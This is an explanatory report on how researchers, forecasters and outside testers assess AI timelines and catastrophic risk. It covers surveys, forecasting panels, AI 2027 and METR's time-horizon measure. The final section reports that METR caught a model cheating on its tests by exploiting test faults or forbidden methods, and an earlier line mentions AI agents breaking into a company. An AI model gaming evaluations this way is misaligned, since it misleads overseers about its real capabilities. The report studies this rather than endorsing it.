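The surveys are decent evidence that researchers expect claim (b), machine superiority within a few decades, more than they did before ChatGPT, but much weaker evidence for any particular decade. Since 2022, both forecasts have moved earlier in every survey, HLMI by about 17 years and full automation by 66. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI moved slightly earlier while full automation moved later.

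### What researchers say about extinction

The figure that newspapers quote most often comes from a different AI Impacts question, which asks how likely future advances in AI are to end up "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median in both years because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers.

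Two other versions of the question went to other respondents. One covered only catastrophes caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other covered only the next 100 years. The 2024 mean across all three versions was 18.2%, based on 1,489 answers. About 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the change in opinion. People answer such questions in round numbers, so when opinion is split near the middle, a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, and on one of the 2023 versions, 51% of respondents had already given at least 10%.

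These answers are also inconsistent. In 2023 the median answer to the question about inability to control AI was 10%, twice the median for the general question, even though a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than one caused by AI in any way. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

The number covers both extinction and futures in which everybody survives but machines permanently hold all the power. Grace says there is some evidence that respondents put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction. Headlines such as "researchers see a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone" are therefore wrong about what AI Impacts asked.

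People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that one group gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answering in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that, as far as she knows, this result has appeared only once, and that someone who believes in a one-in-a-million chance would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She is probably right that rounding can't produce a median of 5%. But the answers aren't very firm if a few examples can change them that much.

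In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, though nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. In 2024, when asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Concern about nearer dangers was more widespread, with 83% saying that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

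### Who answers, and who is missing

About 10% of the people whom AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, down from 15% in 2023. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after the analysts removed those from people invited by mistake. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that would predict a response rate of about 10% for a mailing list of this size. But a normal response rate can still produce a biased sample if the people who answer differ from those who don't.

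Even if researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up about 26% of published AI researchers, compared with 51% of the sample.

Grace has evidence that the true bias is smaller. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave the same median probability of extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. These people probably didn't take a 15-minute survey because they feared AI. Only 10.3% of all respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so at most roughly a tenth were safety campaigners.

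People selected for their concern about AI answer quite differently. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the extinction question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. The comparison with the AI Impacts survey is rough, because the organisers had changed the wording and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced since 2023. But the audience was evidently not much like the AI Impacts respondents.

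Other biases are measurable and seem small. Women responded at about two-thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia also responded less often. They expected HLMI sooner and gave higher probabilities of disaster, so including more of them would make the results more alarming.

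However, the organisers are not neutral. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. She saw no systematic effect on response rates, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports critics' objections to the 2023 survey, including the organisers' links to effective altruism.

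Some critics suspect that AI Impacts shapes its results to please its funders. Grace answers that money for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias to please donors who wanted bias. The second argument is fairly good, but the first is weaker, since the money may be easy to find because donors who fear AI like what the surveys show. Those donors could affect which questions get asked every year and which never do, even without influencing any answers. AI Impacts' best defence is that it publishes its questions and data, so critics can look for slanted questions or redo the analysis, as Adamczewski did.

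### Surveys with other designs

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Müller and Bostrom, shows that forecasts depend on who is asked. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. But 72 of the 170 had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a subject that most AI researchers then avoided. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited AI authors replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

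For a study released in 2025, Cian O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and asked them an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* The team sorted thousands of written answers by hand and acknowledges that this involved subjective judgement. Grace objects that only 4% of the people invited responded and that the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. She is criticising a rival, but her own survey did have a much higher response rate.

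The 3% doesn't refute the AI Impacts figures, because a person can think a catastrophe possible and worry more about something else. But anyone who seriously believed in a 10% chance of human extinction or permanent subjection would have good reason to make it their top concern. Either researchers don't rank their worries by expected harm, or many of those who answer "10%" don't take the number very seriously, and probably both are true.

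O'Donovan's team drew a conclusion closer to the commercial-interest critique. Tech Brew (2025) quotes them as saying that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, meaning that the researchers closest to the technology are less certain about it than the public figures who speak for it, some of whom lead AI companies. This is a fair reason not to treat executives as representatives of the field, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

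In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about methods instead of dates. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Critics of the industry often cite this result because companies have spent heavily on scaling. But companies changed their approaches within a year or two of the survey by adding new training methods to scaling, and respondents may have had different techniques in mind. The result also doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, since a researcher can think that it needs a new idea and expect somebody to have that idea soon.

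In a small poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 52% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% thought it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 people must therefore have given both answers. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. That definition is much easier to meet than HLMI, so the poll does not show that the AI Impacts date has moved from 2042 to 2031.

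Of the 103 respondents, 22% said that AGI was already here. Even with a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and a voluntary online poll is less reliable. The poll also ran a few weeks after Coxon's resignation, which may have affected the answers. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. That is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the AI Impacts survey, but the questions differed, so the two figures are not evidence of a trend.

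### Do company researchers and academics disagree?

If money explains why researchers believe machines will surpass people, those paid by AI companies should believe it more than those paid by universities. There is little evidence on this. When AI Impacts compared groups in 2023, the median respondent in both industry and academia gave at least a 5% chance of human extinction or disempowerment. This rules out the simplest version of the critique, in which only company employees take the danger seriously. The groups may still differ, since one median could be 5% and the other 10%. The industry group also extends well beyond the frontier companies.

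Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, found that academics were more sceptical than frontier-company researchers about explosive growth, which I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of the wider field, half of the respondents rated the argument for an intelligence explosion as unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% rated it as likely.

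The interviews fit the commercial-interest critique and other explanations equally well. Company researchers work with unreleased models and can see how much of their own work those models already do. People who expect an intelligence explosion are also more likely to join a company that is trying to start one, so they may have held that belief before they took the job. The 25 interviews can't separate these explanations, because that would require questioning the same researchers before and after they moved from a university to a company.

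Interviews with volunteers from AI companies also cannot show what AI researchers in general think. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, published conversations with twelve current and former employees of frontier companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about one half, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. But Palisade found its speakers through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

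AI Impacts, by contrast, thinks its survey probably under-represents staff at frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it takes names. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what people inside OpenAI or Anthropic expect, but a better test of whether people elsewhere share the belief. The 2042 date and the 10% median come largely from people with no shares in a frontier company, though many of them still benefit when AI seems important, through grants, students and job offers.

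The 2016 answers are harder to attribute to financial interest. OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell, and Anthropic did not exist. The median respondent that year gave a 5% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. In 2023, after ChatGPT and billions of dollars of investment, the median answer was still 5%.

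## What do forecasters expect, and how accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Forecasters who track their accuracy or publish their models give central dates from 2027 to about 2050 for machines that outperform people at cognitive work. None of them has a twenty-year record, and their record over one to three years is mixed. Forecasters in 2022 greatly underestimated progress on several tests, forecasters in 2025 were about right on test scores, and progress has been somewhat slower than in the best-known fast-progress scenario.

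### The expert panel

The most detailed regular forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in June 2025. Every month its organisers survey more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. They also survey a large sample of the American public and about 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts.

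In spring 2026 the organisers asked when AGI would arrive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
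- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median expert expects the agreement in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which has about an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 (80% × 50%), and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

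In a footnote, the institute also describes AGI as a system that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This is a stricter definition than the one based on the 90th percentile, and the 2050 date does not apply to it.

### Forecasting what the panel will say

There is no agreed test for AGI, so the organisers ask panellists to predict what the panel will later say. This gives the question an answer that doesn't depend on each forecaster's private definition. But it also means that panellists are forecasting opinions about machines, and a panel can be slow to recognise a change or too quick to announce one. The organisers planned to run the panel for about three years, so a question about 2050 also assumes that someone will still be running it then.

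The method caused a mistake in an early report. In 2025 the organisers described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would eventually say that each description fitted best. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose that scenario, but the report presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress.

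Readers objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Consider three experts who all answer 23%:

- The first is certain that the panel will split, with 23% choosing "rapid". She gives "rapid" no chance of winning a majority.
- The second thinks there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will.
- The third thinks there is a 46% chance that half the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects nobody to.

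They give identical answers, although they disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The institute accepted the objection and corrected its summary in November 2025. It now reports that the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem by having respondents estimate the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### Earlier dates from Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

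Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast events and are scored once the outcomes are known. In early 2026 its users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). In 2020 their median forecast was about fifty years away. In July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

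The first of these milestones requires a single system to pass for human in a text conversation, do well on a university-entrance mathematics exam and a set of language puzzles, and learn an old video game. The second requires a harder conversation test, high marks on broad exams and programming problems, and a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions, but neither milestone requires a machine to do a job.

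The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025 its staff and co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. They now forecast three main milestones:

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code |
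| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development.

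These dates have moved a good deal. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In January 2026, his co-author Eli Lifland put AI that matches top experts in 2035. By November, he and his colleagues all gave it at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

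A simple version of their method shows why the dates move so easily. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. If *U* is the uplift now, *D* is the time that *U* − 1 takes to double, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, the wait is:

*D* × log₂(19 / (*U* − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months, which give about 21 months, or May 2028. An uplift of 1.04, which he considered roughly the lowest plausible value, gives spring 2030 by the same formula. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the authors inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, gives late 2027. The authors acknowledge that their existing views may have subconsciously biased their choice of such numbers, though they tried not to look at the results first.

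The November change came mostly from one outside estimate. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. But METR said it would not be surprised by a total rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at the low end AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, although they doubted that any error would overturn their conclusions.

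### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI, by the panel's agreement | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Panel's superforecasters | Same | Median 2047 | Same |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None |
| Metaculus users | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None |
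| AI Futures authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures authors | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |

Some of the spread clearly comes from definitions. Metaculus users put their two milestones about four years apart, although similar numbers of them answer both questions. Some also comes from the conditions attached to the forecasts. Removing the panel's condition that AGI arrives before 2100 moves its central date about seven years later, and the AI Futures dates would presumably be later if they allowed for a pause.

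Definitions can't explain the gap of about twenty years between the AI Futures forecast and the panel's. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone in the AI Futures forecast, must match the very best experts, whereas the panel's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. The harder milestone should come later, but the AI Futures forecast puts it much earlier. The panel also requires a commercial product at a limited price and a majority vote, which might add a few years to its forecast.

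Most of the remaining disagreement is about the world, for instance about how much AI will speed up its own development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement, since people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions. Individual forecasters are also uncertain. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's answers came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

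A forecast that doesn't define what it predicts is harder to use than any of these. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) asks how anyone will grade that prediction a year later, since the report doesn't define AGI.

### What the panel expects on catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the panel also forecast the chance that AI will directly cause a global catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

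| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100. For 2030, the risk increases more than twelvefold, though from a very low level.

These are conditional probabilities, so "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" leaves out the assumption that progress is rapid. Readers can't combine them into one overall figure without estimating how likely each scenario is, and they can't use the panel's earlier 23% as that estimate because it was a share of votes.

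The question also doesn't match claim (c), loss of control or extinction. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity could fall far short of extinction, and it could result from people misusing AI. The question leaves out futures in which machines permanently hold power but nobody dies, which the AI Impacts question about extinction includes. The panel's 10% and the researchers' median of 10% therefore estimate different risks.

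Panellists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

### What old predictions looked like

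Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), the best-known study of older forecasts, found that forecasters tend to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. It used 257 statements about the future of AI, dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell within that range. Experts showed the same pattern as amateurs, and failed predictions looked much like those whose dates had not yet arrived.

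The study is good evidence that expertise in AI did not by itself lead to better date predictions. A prediction 15 to 25 years ahead is near enough to interest an audience and distant enough that few people will remember it, although the study couldn't show that its forecasters chose that range for this reason.

The failed predictions in the collection are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Until human-level AI arrives, the only predictions we can check are ones that were too early. Suppose it arrives in 2040, and forecasters had spread their dates evenly between 2000 and 2080. Their average would be exactly right, yet every prediction that had come due by 2012 would have failed. Famous failures such as Herbert Simon's forecast for 1985 are weak evidence for the same reason, unless someone also counts the people who gave later dates.

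### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested forecasters on questions with nearer dates. From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had four stages and, as Hadshar describes, rewarded both accuracy and persuasive reasoning. For questions that would take too long to resolve, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. The later panel similarly asks its members to predict each other's answers.

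The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)* gives the expert median as 3%, about eight times as high. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at about 9%, while the experts put it at 20%, according to Longterm Wiki. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

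By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, but both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. One of these advances was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

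A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecast of 9.7% scores (1 − 0.097)² ≈ 0.82, a forecast of 24.6% scores 0.57, and an uninformed guess of 50% scores 0.25.

The comparison counts only advances that happened, which is unfair because a person who gave a 100% chance to every imaginable advance would look perfect. Even so, superforecasters were further from the truth than the experts on these questions, which weakens the case for citing them as the sober alternative to AI enthusiasts.

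It is also a reason to give somewhat less weight to their 0.38% extinction estimate. But forecasters who misjudge the speed of progress can still be right about its danger. The tournament scored claims about what machines could do, and no result so far has tested the extinction estimates.

The panel may be making a similar mistake. In spring 2026 its experts predicted the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Their median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The median expert expected models to reach eight-hour tasks in 2030, although that would take fewer than one and a half further doublings. Superforecasters expected it in 2028. In *What Experts and Superforecasters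 Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute itself comments that recent benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Grading *AI 2027* and the 2025 survey

*AI 2027* made enough dated predictions to grade. They can fairly be treated as a forecast because the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, as Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026), though Lifland's own dates were later.

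*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, progress predicted to take ten months would take about fifteen. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August gave a range of 70–90%.

The predictions behind the overall figure varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. The measure on which the rest of the scenario most depends, how much AI speeds up AI research, was furthest behind. It was at roughly a sixth of the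 level predicted for that point, partly because the starting estimate was too high.

The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends on the method. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. But they publish every prediction and outcome in a spreadsheet, and the first grade they gave themselves was unflattering.

By November the same authors, using METR's estimate, put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. A reader would have concluded from the February grade that their forecast was too early, but from the November figures that it was too late.

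The AI Futures Project also helped run a survey in which 413 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The benchmark forecasts still contained errors. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, for example, but the actual score was 81%. The revenue forecast was further off, as the leading companies together earned about twice what respondents expected.

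Benaich's record also shows no simple direction. According to Lee, two of the ten predictions in Benaich's report for the previous year came true, five came partly true and three failed, by the report's own grading.

### Do errors follow financial interest?

If commercial interest explains the early dates in AI forecasts, people with a stake in AI should predict advances too early more often than people without one when both answer the same questions. No study has settled whether they do.

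The evidence that best fits the critique concerns company leaders. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions. Of the five that had come due by September 2026, four had failed, all because they expected change too early. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, made three of these, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made the fourth, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the site selects the most prominent predictions and doesn't compare them with predictions by people who had nothing to gain. Predictions that expect change too early are also easier to catch than those that expect it too late.

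Company leaders expect faster progress in AI than other forecasters do. Murphy and colleagues report that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders say about imminent superintelligence. Nobody can tell which group is more accurate until more of the forecast dates arrive.

Among ordinary experts the difference seems to disappear. In the panel's first three surveys, the organisers made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and people from industry. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against a broad effect of working in the AI industry. But only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading companies, so the average could hide a strong effect among those 20.

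Some forecasts have been too low. The superforecasters of 2022, most of whom had no stake in AI companies, expected too little progress. Forecasters in the 2025 survey underestimated how much the companies would earn, the figure that hype would be most likely to inflate.

People who own no shares in a frontier AI company can also predict progress too soon. Three staff at AI Futures, a non-profit, who shared their names came 10th, 16th and 41st of the 413 forecasters in the 2025 survey, and each did worst on a benchmark where he had predicted too much progress. They want companies to slow down, although their influence depends on people taking short timelines seriously.

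A proper test would record each forecaster's employer and investments in advance, ask everyone the same questions about what will happen by set dates, and later compare how far off each person was and in which direction. The expert panel already records where people work, and many of its questions will have answers by 2030. If its organisers also recorded shareholdings, they could run most of this test.

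### From next year's scores to 2050

Good forecasters can predict further ahead than others, but not very far. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The year 2050 is more than 8,000 days away. AI systems now appear to match superforecasters on such questions, but neither group has a twenty-year record.

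A good short-term record still shows that a forecaster follows the field closely and doesn't simply repeat what companies say, so it is reasonable to trust her more about next year's test scores or revenue. Repeated errors in one direction are also useful, because a group that keeps expecting too little progress should probably make its nearer dates earlier. This applies to the panel's dates for software tasks.

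Predicting a date for AGI from forecasts of test scores requires further assumptions about how scores translate into real work, how much AI will speed up research, and whether money, chips and electricity will keep up. Forecasters can agree about next year's scores and disagree about all of these. In the 2025 survey, people whose median date for machines better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030 or earlier forecast about as accurately as people with later dates. The AI Futures Project suggested that, since forecasters were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030, the world might naively seem on track for 2030. The same reasoning, applied to the people with later dates, would support a later date just as well.

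The accuracy of past forecasts therefore doesn't show whether the panel's 2050 or AI Futures' 2027 is more likely to be right. The AI Futures forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher can be checked soon. It will have been wrong if none exists by January 2028, unless companies or governments have deliberately slowed development by then. The forecast is conditional on no such slowdown, so it couldn't be scored if one occurred.

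## What does measured progress show, and who did the measuring?

Testers outside the AI companies have found rapid progress since 2023 on self-contained computer tasks with checkable answers. The companies' own figures suggest that machines now do a good share of AI research, but outsiders can verify very little of this. Evidence from ordinary businesses is less dramatic. Most of these measurements concern claim (a), machine superiority, and claim (b), that it will come within years or decades. The best recent evidence on claim (c), loss of control or extinction, is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) broke into a real company.

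### Who pays the outside testers?

Three non-profits produce many of the measurements that people cite in this dispute. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability. ARC Prize designs puzzles that ordinary people can solve but that are meant to be hard for AI models. METR and Epoch AI both disclose where their money comes from, and Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists the work it does for AI companies.

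| Tester | Main sources of money | What it gets from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Model access and a large amount of free use, but no money |
| Epoch AI | Mainly Coefficient Giving, a foundation | Contracts for particular projects with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others |
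| ARC Prize | Donations | Early access to some models |

METR also refuses donations from people who work at frontier companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, earlier described a looser rule that let employees give if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of METR's funding.

Testers can do without a company's money more easily than they can do without access to its models, because a company can stop inviting a tester it dislikes. METR (2026) signed a non-disclosure agreement when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

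Epoch AI has closer financial ties to the industry. Besides its contracts, it keeps part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. Jaan Tallinn, who led the first large investment in Anthropic, gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. Epoch's listed grants from Coefficient Giving since 2022 total about $48 million, nearly half of it from October 2026. Coefficient Giving also funds a great deal of work on catastrophic risks from AI.

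Donors who fear AI and shareholders who want it to succeed would both welcome a steep upward curve, so their interests don't cancel out. The best protection against bias is publication. METR releases its analysis code and raw data, so readers can redo the calculations. They can't rerun all the tests, because many of the tasks are private.

### METR's time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure, which is roughly as follows:

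1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt more than a hundred tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. If *t* is that time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* controls how steeply success falls off, the curve is P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)*ᵏ*).

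The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. If *k* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task, and a 90% chance only on tasks of under two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
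| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR originally found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After a revision in January 2026, it put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Estimates for individual models also changed, with GPT-5's horizon rising from 137 minutes on the old set of tasks to 214 on the new one. METR (2026) notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old margins of error, but those margins were wide. The first four values in the table come from the January revision. In March, METR corrected a further mistake that had inflated recent models' values by up to 20%.

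METR now warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks. It caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating, by exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method instead of solving the task, more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model's horizon is about 11 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures, which is its usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400. METR considers none of these a robust measurement, so its series can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

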